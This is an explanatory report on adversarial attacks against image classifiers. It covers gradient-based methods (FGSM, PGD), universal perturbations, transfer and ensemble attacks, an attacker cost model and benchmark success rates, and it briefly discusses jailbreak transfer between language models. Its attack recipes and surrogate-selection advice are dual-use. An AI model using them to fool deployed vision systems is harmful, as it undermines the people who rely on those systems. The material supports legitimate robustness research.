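# Can attacks on machine vision be automated and repeated across many targets?

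## Adversarial images and the cost of repeating an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it while a person still reads it correctly. In machine vision the input is an image, and people often cannot see the alteration. The basic methods for making such images are more than a decade old, each can be written as a one-line formula, and they work very reliably for an attacker who has a full copy of the model. An attacker who wants to fool many models or products, or to use many images, also needs the work from one attempt to carry over to the next, or software that can redo it with little effort.

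### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 of them, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, and each is usually a whole number from 0 to 255. An image classifier is a function that takes these numbers and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. A last step called the softmax turns the final scores into positive numbers that add up to one. People read these as the probability of each label given the image, and the classifier's answer is the label with the largest number.

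Training sets the network's weights (also called parameters, written θ). A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on an image x whose correct label is y. The loss is low if the network gives y a high probability and high otherwise. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change for a tiny change in each weight, and nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation can give the gradient with respect to the pixels. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses that gradient to nudge the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

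### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier assign it a wrong label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine. For every network and sample they tried, they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original, and they named these images adversarial examples. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich".

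Whether a change to an image fools a network depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes of typically about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) made the networks misread every altered digit. Random noise of size 1 left the digits hardly readable for people, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right.

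In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces evasion attacks to theoretical work from 1988 and to spam filters in 2004. It credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding the gradient approach in 2013.

Szegedy and colleagues also ran the first test of reuse. They fed examples built for one MNIST network to others, which misread between 2% and 87% of them. One deliberately crude classifier misread 21.2% of the *unaltered* training images and between 21.1% and 35.2% of the examples built for other networks, so the attack did not cause most of its errors. In a cleaner test, the researchers split the training images into two halves with no images in common. Examples built for a network trained on the first half raised the error of a network of the same design, trained on the second half, from 2.1% to only 5.9%. When the researchers enlarged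 the same perturbations to a size of 0.1, making them more visible, the error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of that size.

### The attacker's problem and two ways to solve it

Later work mostly turned the problem round. The attacker no longer looks for the smallest change that works. He fixes a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value (often written as a fraction of 255, such as 8/255), and does as much damage as he can within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this its standard form:

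maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ in which no value exceeds ε in size.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves this roughly, in one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed to compute the gradient of the loss for each pixel value and then move every value by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

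x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a crude step works because neural networks behave linearly enough for many small changes to add up. A single linear unit shows the effect. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of values. With invented figures of 150,528 values, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the shift is about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically shifting the sum by less than 0.03.

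The method needs very little computation, only one gradient calculation per image. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it drove a simple softmax classifier to an error rate of 99.9% and a stronger network to 89.4%. On small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%. In the best-known example, a photograph of a panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. These values of ε are not directly comparable because the pixel scale and preprocessing differ between experiments. A change of a quarter of the full pixel range would be obvious in a photograph but leaves a black-and-white digit legible.

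Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. It usually starts from a random point within the budget, moves each value by a small amount α along the sign of the gradient, computes the gradient afresh at the new point, and repeats. After every step a projection, written Π, pulls any value that lies outside the budget back to its edge:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

PGD requires one gradient calculation per step, so a run of 20 steps takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM. The extra computation is worthwhile. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that FGSM turned out to underestimate worst-case vulnerability, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that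 the runs ended at very similar losses. From these experiments, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but they acknowledged that the search could have missed isolated points with much higher losses.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Both methods use the gradient, and computing it requires the model's parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model, the one they want to fool. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most the model's outputs. NIST also recognises grey-box attacks, such as those where the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker without access to the parameters still has two options.

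In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the image on a surrogate model he has full access to, then uses it on the target. This is weaker than an attack prepared on the target itself. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to withstand attack kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks.

In a query attack, the attacker sends many slightly different inputs to the target and learns from its answers. Score-based attacks use the target's confidence scores, while decision-based attacks use only the final label. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A program can easily send that many, but if each new image needs its own search, the attacker pays for the queries again each time. At a hypothetical fee of $0.001 per query, 1,000 queries would add $1 to the cost of each image.

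*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) rates white-box attacks as generally impractical, because the attacker would have to know everything about the victim's systems and data. It gives this as the likely reason why few adversarial attacks are seen in practice. That reasoning holds for a bank's private model, but much less for a product built on an open model, whose parameters anyone can download.

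Attackers also differ in what they count as success. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer and is therefore easier. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wanted. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, defines it for classifiers as the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the total number of adversarial examples. For object detectors, which must also locate objects, it lists other measures, including the share of objects the detector misses. The definition for classifiers can still give an inflated rate if a study counts every error on altered images, because the model would have misread some of those images anyway, as with the crude MNIST classifier above.

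### What scaling means

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) defines scalable attacks in the context of ordinary computer crime. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the total cost, or C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N targets. Spam is an obvious example. An attack is not scalable if its cost grows in proportion to N, and Herley includes in this class any attack that requires effort per target or physical proximity. He considers scalable attacks a minority of all attack types.

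For adversarial images, reuse can happen in four ways, and success in one does not bring the others with it.

An attack may carry over from one image to another. The extreme case is a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that causes errors when added to many different images. Without one, an attacker can still automate the attack by having software run PGD separately on each image, but every run takes computing time.

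An attack may also carry over from one model to another, which transfer attacks rely on. Guo and colleagues distinguish transfer between architectures, between training datasets and between tasks, such as from classification to object detection.

An adversarial patch or other printed pattern has to keep working after it is printed and photographed, in changing light and from odd viewing angles. Reusing one pattern that works from every angle saves design work, but somebody still has to carry it to each new location.

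The last kind is reuse over time. Vendors retrain models and add filters, so an attack that worked in March may fail in May. Using an attack on many targets can make it stop working sooner. Herley points out that broadcast attacks are highly visible, which alerts defenders and attracts competing attackers.

### The expected cost of a success

All of this fits into a short formula. Let F be the fixed cost, what the attacker spends once to develop the attack, and m the marginal cost of each further attempt. After N attempts he has spent F + mN. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, he can expect Np successes, so the expected cost per success is

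F/(Np) + m/p

The following figures are invented only to show how the formula behaves, with F = $1,000, m = $0.10 and p = 0.5.

| Attempts (N) | Fixed cost per success | Marginal cost per success | Total per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200.00 | $0.20 | $200.20 |
| 100 | $20.00 | $0.20 | $20.20 |
| 1,000 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.20 |
| 10,000 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| 100,000 | $0.02 | $0.20 | $0.22 |

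The cost per success can never fall below m/p, here 20 cents, however many attempts the attacker makes. Both terms are divided by the success rate, so if p falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the cost at 10,000 attempts rises tenfold, to $4.00. If the defender changes the model after every 100 attempts and the attacker has to develop the attack anew each time, the cost stays at $20.20 per success no matter how long the attacker continues.

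By Herley's test, the same attack is scalable at first but stops being scalable as the number of attempts grows. Going from 10 attempts to 20 raises the total cost only from $1,001 to $1,002, but going from one million to two million nearly doubles it, from $101,000 to $201,000.

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) published the closest model in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, which treats the attacker and defender as players in a game. The attacker pays initial costs F (gathering intelligence, training a surrogate) and a cost m for each example (computing, any fee per prediction). Each example succeeds with probability p. The attacker earns a reward for each success and may pay a penalty R for each failure. With N examples and no penalty, the attacker breaks even when the reward is F/(Np) + m/p. A penalty raises the break-even reward by R(1 − p)/p. Samsinger and colleagues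 concluded that the most influential factor in practice might be N, the maximum number of adversarial examples the attacker can submit.

Sources disagree about whether failed attempts add to an attacker's costs. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, write about cyberattacks in general and estimate that if 10% of attempts fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects to this kind of assumption for systems that screen content or detect intrusions, where a flagged query can trigger rate limits, a block or human review. Even "stealthy" query attacks, which cut the flagged queries to a few hundred, leave enough to alert a defender. In the invented example, losing a $2 account to a block for every failure would raise the cost per success at 10,000 attempts from $0.40 to $2.40. For query attacks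 on guarded services, it seems safer to assume that failures add costs. Transfer attacks send far fewer suspicious inputs, so the assumption that failures add none is closer to right for them.

Carlini and colleagues use a similar calculation to explain why attackers favour popular software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have reason to spread the large fixed cost over many targets. The researchers expect language models to lower that cost.

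The formula has two weaknesses. First, it treats p as a single number, but a p of 0.5 can mean either that half the attempts succeed on every product or that the attack always works on half the products and never on the others. In the second case, the attacker can use a few trial runs to learn which products to stop spending on. Second, making a system misread an image does not by itself earn the attacker anything. Herley argues that an attacker's costs include finding worthwhile victims and turning access into money, which for many crimes is the harder part.

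### Which evidence bears on which quantity

Theory can explain why a perturbation made for one model should work on another, and under what assumptions, but it does not predict how often a given product will fail. Measuring success rates requires laboratory experiments, where researchers choose the images, the surrogate and the target and can change one thing at a time. These experiments give fairly good estimates of p and the computing part of m. They provide little information about F, and Samsinger and colleagues complain that most papers on attacks disregard the cost of making adversarial examples altogether.

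Tests on commercial products measure p on the day of the test, against defences the researcher cannot see. They show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone would carry it out. NIST lists several cases in which researchers evaded commercial malware and email filters, and notes that these did not result in attacks in the wild. Only observation of real attackers shows which methods people choose when their own money is at stake, but it misses undetected attacks. Surveys of the people who run these systems record what they have noticed and what they worry about. A respondent who reports no attacks may have had none, or may have been unable to detect them.

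## Theory: why one perturbation can fool many models

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one network and found that they sometimes fooled another network trained on different images. Goodfellow and colleagues found that models that misclassify the same adversarial example often give it the same wrong label. Accidents in the training of a single network would not produce either pattern, so researchers have all looked for an explanation in what separately trained models have in common.

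### Many small changes that add up

In the linear unit described earlier, an attack that follows the signs of the weights moves the score by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. With n = 150,528, m = 0.001 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 4.7. If all the weights are the same size, a perturbation with random signs typically moves the score by only εm√n, or about 0.012. In a two-class model whose score is the logarithm of the odds, a shift of 4.7 multiplies the odds by about 110, while a shift of 0.012 changes them by about 1%.

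A second model will have different weights, but the same perturbation can still work if they roughly resemble the first model's. Suppose the second model's weights are also of size 0.001 and match the signs of the first model's weights for a share q of the pixel values. The perturbation then moves its score by εmn(2q − 1). With q at 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, the shift is 0.47. That is a tenth of the effect on the first model, but nearly 40 times the effect of random noise. The perturbation can also be reused across images, because in a linear model the best perturbation depends only on the weights and on which way the attacker wants to push the score.

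Deep networks are not linear, so Goodfellow and colleagues further hypothesised that networks trained by the usual methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, and that this classifier is much the same whichever sample of the data is used. To test this, they generated adversarial digits using a deep network and gave them to two simple classifiers. One was linear up to its final softmax, and the other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is strongly non-linear and gives confident answers only close to certain reference points. On digits that both the deep network and the simple classifier misclassified, the linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but does not explain every shared mistake.

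The evidence is weaker for larger images. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, cite a 2017 finding by Liu and colleagues that the aligned-weights explanation did not hold for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

If networks were nearly linear, one large step along the gradient would work as well as many small ones. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports benchmark results that test this, using attacks computed on a surrogate model, the common image classifier ResNet-50. On ResNet-50 itself, one step of FGSM caused errors on 49.2% of images and ten small steps with the same budget caused errors on 99.6%, so the network is far from linear at that scale. On VGG-16, another image classifier, the single step was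 more effective, causing errors on 54.6% of images compared with 36.5% for ten steps. A plausible explanation is that the first step mostly follows a direction the two models share, while the later steps exploit details peculiar to ResNet-50.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

If a perturbation only has to point roughly along the gradient, many should work. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to count them by looking for perturbations at right angles to one another that each still caused an error. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles, and at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of α with the gradient. An attacker who accepts perturbations a fifth as efficient as one along the gradient (α = 0.2) therefore has up to 25 perpendicular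 ones to choose from.

For two simple networks trained on MNIST digits, the researchers found an average of 44.28 such directions on the surrogate, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%, which suggests that the errors form a continuous region rather than isolated points.

Later papers tend to repeat the figure of about 25, but the figures for two convolutional networks were only 15.18 and 2.24. These networks slide small filters across the image and are much closer to what vision products use. The perturbations were also large, each with a total length of 5. Spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, that is about 0.18 per pixel, nearly six times 8/255. *PubDef* (2023), which proposes a defence against transfer attacks, did a similar analysis on small colour photographs. It analysed 264 adversarial versions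 of an image and found some evidence that they lie in a few common directions, but mainly for those built on surrogates hardened against attack.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distances to models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted class changes. In the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the average digit, and the target's boundary was an average of 0.32 from the surrogate's. Even when the target had trained on adversarial examples, the gap was only 0.63. A perturbation of length 5 goes well past both boundaries in the average case. Attacks that stop just beyond the surrogate's boundary have less margin and should transfer less often. The gaps were much larger when the surrogate was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, probably because of how the researchers' version handled ten classes.

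One of their attacks needs no surrogate. They averaged all the 3s and all the 7s in MNIST and shifted each digit along the difference between the two averages, far enough to leave a faint trace of the other digit in some images. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a simple neural network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. They also proved that, under certain conditions on the data and on a model's internal features, a shift of this kind has a nonzero probability of fooling the model. This guarantee is weak because the probability could be tiny.

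Transfer can also fail completely between two accurate but fragile models. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by adding a marker to two central pixels of each digit. The two values had the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3. A linear model cannot use this relation, but a quadratic model, which can multiply pixel values together, relied on it. Small changes still fooled each model, but those that fooled one did not fool the other. An attacker could fool both only by combining the two perturbations. Without the marker, more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred between the same two kinds of model. The marker is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset behaves like this.

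### Fragile features in the data

The marker experiment suggests that transfer depends on which patterns in the data the models learn to use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues built their explanation on this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. In a two-class problem with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero, meaning the number tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker makes the worst change to the image that the budget allows.

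Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label. Some of these patterns make no sense to people and flip under tiny changes to the image. Ilyas and colleagues call them non-robust features. Because the patterns are in the data, networks with different designs are likely to learn similar ones, and a perturbation that flips a pattern should then affect every network that uses it.

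Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain useful information about classes. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose another class, such as cat. Using a standard network's gradients, they altered the image slightly until that network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They built a whole training set this way, which looks mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

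| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on an ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The most telling result is in the bottom row, where every dog was relabeled "cat". A network that had learned the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The actual score of 43.7% is hard to explain unless the perturbations carried patterns that also occur in real cats.

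To test transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered with a ResNet-50 and relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these images were also, when trained normally, the ones most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The theory predicts this pattern, although five designs are a small sample.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) objected that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features, the kind that people can see. Goh estimated that these traces explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random version. The objection is weaker for the fixed version because the robust features in each image mostly point to the wrong answer.

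Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but point out that Nakkiran designed the perturbations not to transfer and that a new network could not learn to classify from them. The result therefore limits their claim about why adversarial examples exist, but is consistent with their claim about why some transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) develops the same distinction and calls the examples that don't rely on patterns in the data "adversarial bugs". A white-box success rate includes both kinds, so it is a poor predictor of how well an attack will work on another model.

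### Gradient alignment and the choice of surrogate

An attacker usually has several possible surrogates and would like to know which to use. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, analysed this by treating the target's loss as linear close to the image. Suppose the attacker makes a perturbation of total length r along the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss then rises by approximately

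r · ‖∇L_target‖ · cos θ

where ‖∇L_target‖ is the size of the target's gradient with respect to the pixels and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A white-box attacker has the target's own gradient, so cos θ is 1. With a surrogate for which it is 0.2, the attack has a fifth of the effect, and the attacker needs a perturbation five times as large to make up the difference. The size of the target's gradient affects both attackers equally. Training that shrinks it, such as stronger regularisation (a penalty on complex solutions), should make the model harder to attack by either route.

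Demontis and colleagues also consider how stable the surrogate's loss is. The loss of a complex model can be bumpy, with peaks that depend on the images it trained on. An attack that climbs such a peak may fail even on a model of the same design trained on other data. A simpler model has a smoother loss, so the attack is more likely to end at a point where other models' loss is also high. They report that their analysis was confirmed by experiments on digits, faces and Android malware, with models ranging from logistic regression to neural networks.

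This may also be why one-step FGSM transferred better from ResNet-50 than ten small steps did. A version of the ten-step attack smooths out some of the bumps by keeping a running average of past gradients. Wang and colleagues found that this version raised the error rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%, while still fooling ResNet-50 almost every time.

Klause and Bunzel's experiments with 20 convolutional networks give some support to the preference for simple surrogates. AlexNet, one of the oldest and simplest, was the best surrogate for 8 of 14 attacks, and the largest RegNet was the worst for 8. But most of the attacks succeeded 92% to 94% of the time on networks they had not been built for, compared with an average of about 87% on the networks they had been built for. Targeted PGD also transferred more often than untargeted PGD (75% against 46%), although its goal is harder. Both results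 are the opposite of what one would expect, so the ranking of surrogates is only modest evidence.

The formula is of limited practical use to an attacker, because calculating cos θ requires the target's gradient, and an attacker who has that gradient does not need a surrogate. A company testing its own model can use the formula to see which public models would make dangerous surrogates. An outside attacker can follow the advice about simplicity but cannot check the alignment in advance. The formula's linear approximation also becomes less reliable as the perturbation grows.

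### Similar representations

A measure of similarity that is easier to obtain would help. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that one of its inner layers produces. Several researchers suspect that attacks transfer between models with similar representations. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) proposes this for language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training.

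The usual measure of similarity between image classifiers is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers feed the same images to two networks and measure how similarly each network represents every pair of images. CKA scores the agreement between the two sets of similarities from 0 to 1. Klause and Bunzel compared CKA scores with transfer rates for their 20 networks and found no consistent correlation for any attack. A decision tree, which splits the data by simple rules, accurately predicted the success rates of some attacks from CKA scores and the number of layers. However, those rates varied by only about 3 percentage points between networks, so predicting the average every time would also have given a very small error.

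*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) nevertheless recommends choosing test surrogates by CKA, some with scores above about 0.55 and some below about 0.35. It proposes this as a practical substitute for mapping the directions that models share, and presents no new experiments. Other measures may work better. *AnchorRep* (2026), a defence for language models, compares 20 models using four metrics, one of which considers only how far each model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

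*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why two networks can behave similarly without having similar representations. Suppose one network represents an image as a list of numbers and calculates its score as a weighted sum of them. A second network rotates that representation, mixing the numbers together, and its final weights undo the rotation. Both networks give exactly the same score for every image, so any pixel perturbation that fools one fools the other.

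An attack on the representation itself does not carry over in this way. Suppose an attacker adds the best possible change directly to the first network's representation, then adds the same change to the second's. If the two representations differ by a random rotation, the effect on the second network averages zero. Its typical size is 1/√H of the original effect, or about 4% when H = 512, and half the time it pushes the score in the wrong direction.

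The researchers tested this on ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They looked for one fixed change that would make images of one CIFAR-10 class look like another. When they applied it to the pixels, it worked about as well on new networks as on those it was built for, or slightly less well. When they applied it to an inner layer, it mostly failed on new networks, though it occasionally worked at the first layer. The test favoured pixel attacks, because all ten networks had the same design and training data and the smallest perturbation budget was 0.25, far above the usual 8/255.

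Attacks on representations did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) one open language model on three datasets and saved 13 versions. Attacks on the internal inputs of one version regularly worked on the others. The average cosine between two versions' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. CKA did not separate the two groups as well, since some independent pairs also scored as high as 0.99. This is because CKA compares the similarities between inputs, which stay the same when a representation is rotated, even though a rotation is enough to stop this kind of attack.

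The same account may explain why other researchers failed to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models. In many of these models, an adapter converts the vision encoder's output into input for the language model. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image therefore acts on the language model like a change to its internal representation. They found that the adapters' outputs differed between every pair of models they compared.

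Their proof has limited relevance to pixel attacks. Two networks that compute the same function must have the same weaknesses, but two real products never compute exactly the same function, and the proof does not establish how different they must be for an attack to fail. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation and that no one has proved their similarity measures sufficient to predict transfer. They also note a hypothesis that the representations of large models become more alike as the models grow. If so, attacks that now work only between closely related models could work across a wider range of models.

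### What theory leaves out

These explanations are compatible, and together they give good reasons to expect models trained on similar data for the same task to share weaknesses. In the cost formula from the previous section, the success rate p should therefore be above zero for a reasonable surrogate. But the explanations don't give the value of p for a product whose training data, design and filters are unknown, or how much of the fixed cost F goes on finding a surrogate that works.

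Cox and Bunzel consider it infeasible to find all the adversarial directions that a model shares with every possible surrogate, so even a defender with full access to the product cannot calculate them completely. An attacker has less information but an easier task, since one working direction is enough. Theory suggests starting with a simple surrogate, or with the original open model if the product is a fine-tuned copy. The attack may take one attempt or several hundred, depending on the product, and the attacker finds out by testing images on it.

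## Experiments on reusing a perturbation across images and classifiers

Researchers who have full copies of both the surrogate and the target can directly measure how often a perturbation transfers from the surrogate to the target. In these experiments, both models are research classifiers, and the target receives the altered image exactly as the attack program produced it, without the image passing through a camera or an upload form.

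### One pattern for many images

The cheapest kind of reuse is across images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern v that would change a classifier's answer on most photographs without moving any pixel value by more than 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. They built it from a set of training images:

1. Start with v equal to zero everywhere.
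2. Add v to the next image in the set. If this already changes the classifier's label, move on.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that pushes this image, with v added, across the nearest decision boundary.
4. Add the extra change to v, then pull any value beyond the limit of 10 back to the limit.
5. Keep going through the set until v changes the label on the desired share of the images.

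The corrections for different images were mostly compatible, although each could easily have undone the effect on earlier images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues think this is because the decision boundaries around different images have similar orientations. To check, they found the shortest route from each image in a sample to the boundary and kept the 100 directions that best summarised these routes. A random pattern built from those directions changed the label on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random pattern of the same size.

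For the main test, the researchers used 10,000 images to build a pattern for each of six networks, then tested each pattern on 50,000 ImageNet photographs they had not used to build it.

| Pattern built for | Labels changed, same network | Labels changed, other five networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
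| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

On average, a pattern changed 84% of the labels on the network it was computed for and 52% on the other five. These figures include changes from one wrong label to another, so they are not quite attack success rates. The attacker also has little control over the new labels, because most images were given one of a few dominant labels that the algorithm found without being given a target. All six networks date from 2016 or earlier, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

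In the cost formula, a universal perturbation is nearly all fixed cost, because once the pattern exists, attacking another image takes one addition per pixel value. The fixed cost can also be modest. A pattern computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of labels. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes later methods that need few images or none.

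An attacker can also replace a pattern easily. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues produced quite different patterns for the same network by shuffling the training images, so a filter that recognises one pattern may miss another. They also retrained VGG-F on images carrying ten such patterns. A new pattern built for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7% before retraining, and a second round of retraining did not improve this further.

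### Why attacks overfit to their surrogate

Most later work computes a separate perturbation for each image and tries to make it work on other models too. The basic iterative attack does this badly. It did much worse on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, yet VGG-16 was the easiest of seven undefended targets in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. On the hardest, the attack caused errors on only 7.5% of images.

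*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares a perturbation's failure to transfer from a surrogate model to a target with ordinary overfitting, where a model learns its training data too closely and does poorly on new data. The surrogate corresponds to the training data, and the target to the new data. The surrogate's loss does not distinguish weaknesses that other models share from quirks of that one network. The remedies resemble those for ordinary overfitting.

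One way to make an attack work on more models is to smooth the gradient. The program can use momentum, the running average of past gradients described earlier, and can also average gradients from several points around the current image. Some methods look for flat peaks, where the loss stays high even if the image shifts a little, because the attack is then more likely to work on a slightly different model.

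Another method is to transform the image before each gradient calculation, for example by resizing it, rotating parts of it or shuffling its blocks. The program averages the gradients over the transformed copies. A perturbation that raises the loss on every copy cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

The third remedy is to use more surrogates. An ensemble attack with T surrogates minimises or maximises the average loss,

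(1/T) · Σ L(fᵢ(x + δ), y), summed over surrogates f₁ to f_T.

Liu and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 64 ImageNet classifiers against seven others, using targeted attacks with ε = 8/255 on 100 images. The success rate roughly followed

success rate = α · log T + C,

where α depends on the target model and C also on such things as the chosen label. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, at least until the rate nears 100%. The computation grows in proportion to T, so returns diminish quickly. Going from one surrogate to two adds one gradient calculation per step, while going from 32 to 64 adds 32 for a similar gain.

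Plain averaging can also fail in large ensembles. Liu and colleagues found that with up to 30 surrogates, the gradients increasingly conflicted and cancelled out, until the attack stopped making progress. They avoided this with a method that favours directions on which the surrogates agree.

An attacker can save time and memory by using only part of the ensemble at each step. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), a run with four surrogates took 5.4 minutes and 18.4 GB of memory. Using two of the four at each step cut this to 3.1 minutes and 11.2 GB, while average success fell only from 45.2% to 44.4%.

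### The 2026 benchmark

Published success rates for these methods were hard to compare because researchers had tested them under different conditions. Wang, Ge and colleagues sorted more than a hundred transfer attacks into six families and ran them under common settings, with 1,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and, by default, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The undefended targets were three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers, a newer design that splits an image into patches and computes how they relate to one another.

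The benchmark also covers attacks with new objectives, usually designed to disrupt a network's inner layers instead of its final scores. Other attacks modify the surrogate by retraining it or changing how it computes gradients. The last family trains a second network, a generator, to produce perturbations directly. Training the generator adds work up front, but it can then perturb each new image without a separate search.

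Wang, Ge and colleagues publish averages that include the surrogate, on which most attacks succeed nearly every time, and five defended models. The table below averages their results over undefended targets only. It shows the best attack in each family and two older attacks for comparison.

| Family | Attack | Other convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative attack | I-FGSM | 29.3% | 12.3% |
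| The same with momentum | MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| Smoother gradients | MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| Input transformations | OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| New objectives | BFA | 90.4% | 73.5% |
| Modified surrogate | DRA | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| Generators | LTP | 99.0% | 78.9% |
| Ensembles | MBA | (used as surrogates) | 71.0% |

Attacks have improved greatly since the early ones. OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, used a single surrogate of a different design and still caused the transformers to misclassify about 95% of images. The benchmark does not measure how much computation each attack needs, although Wang, Ge and colleagues note that many recent attacks are strong because they calculate many gradients per step.

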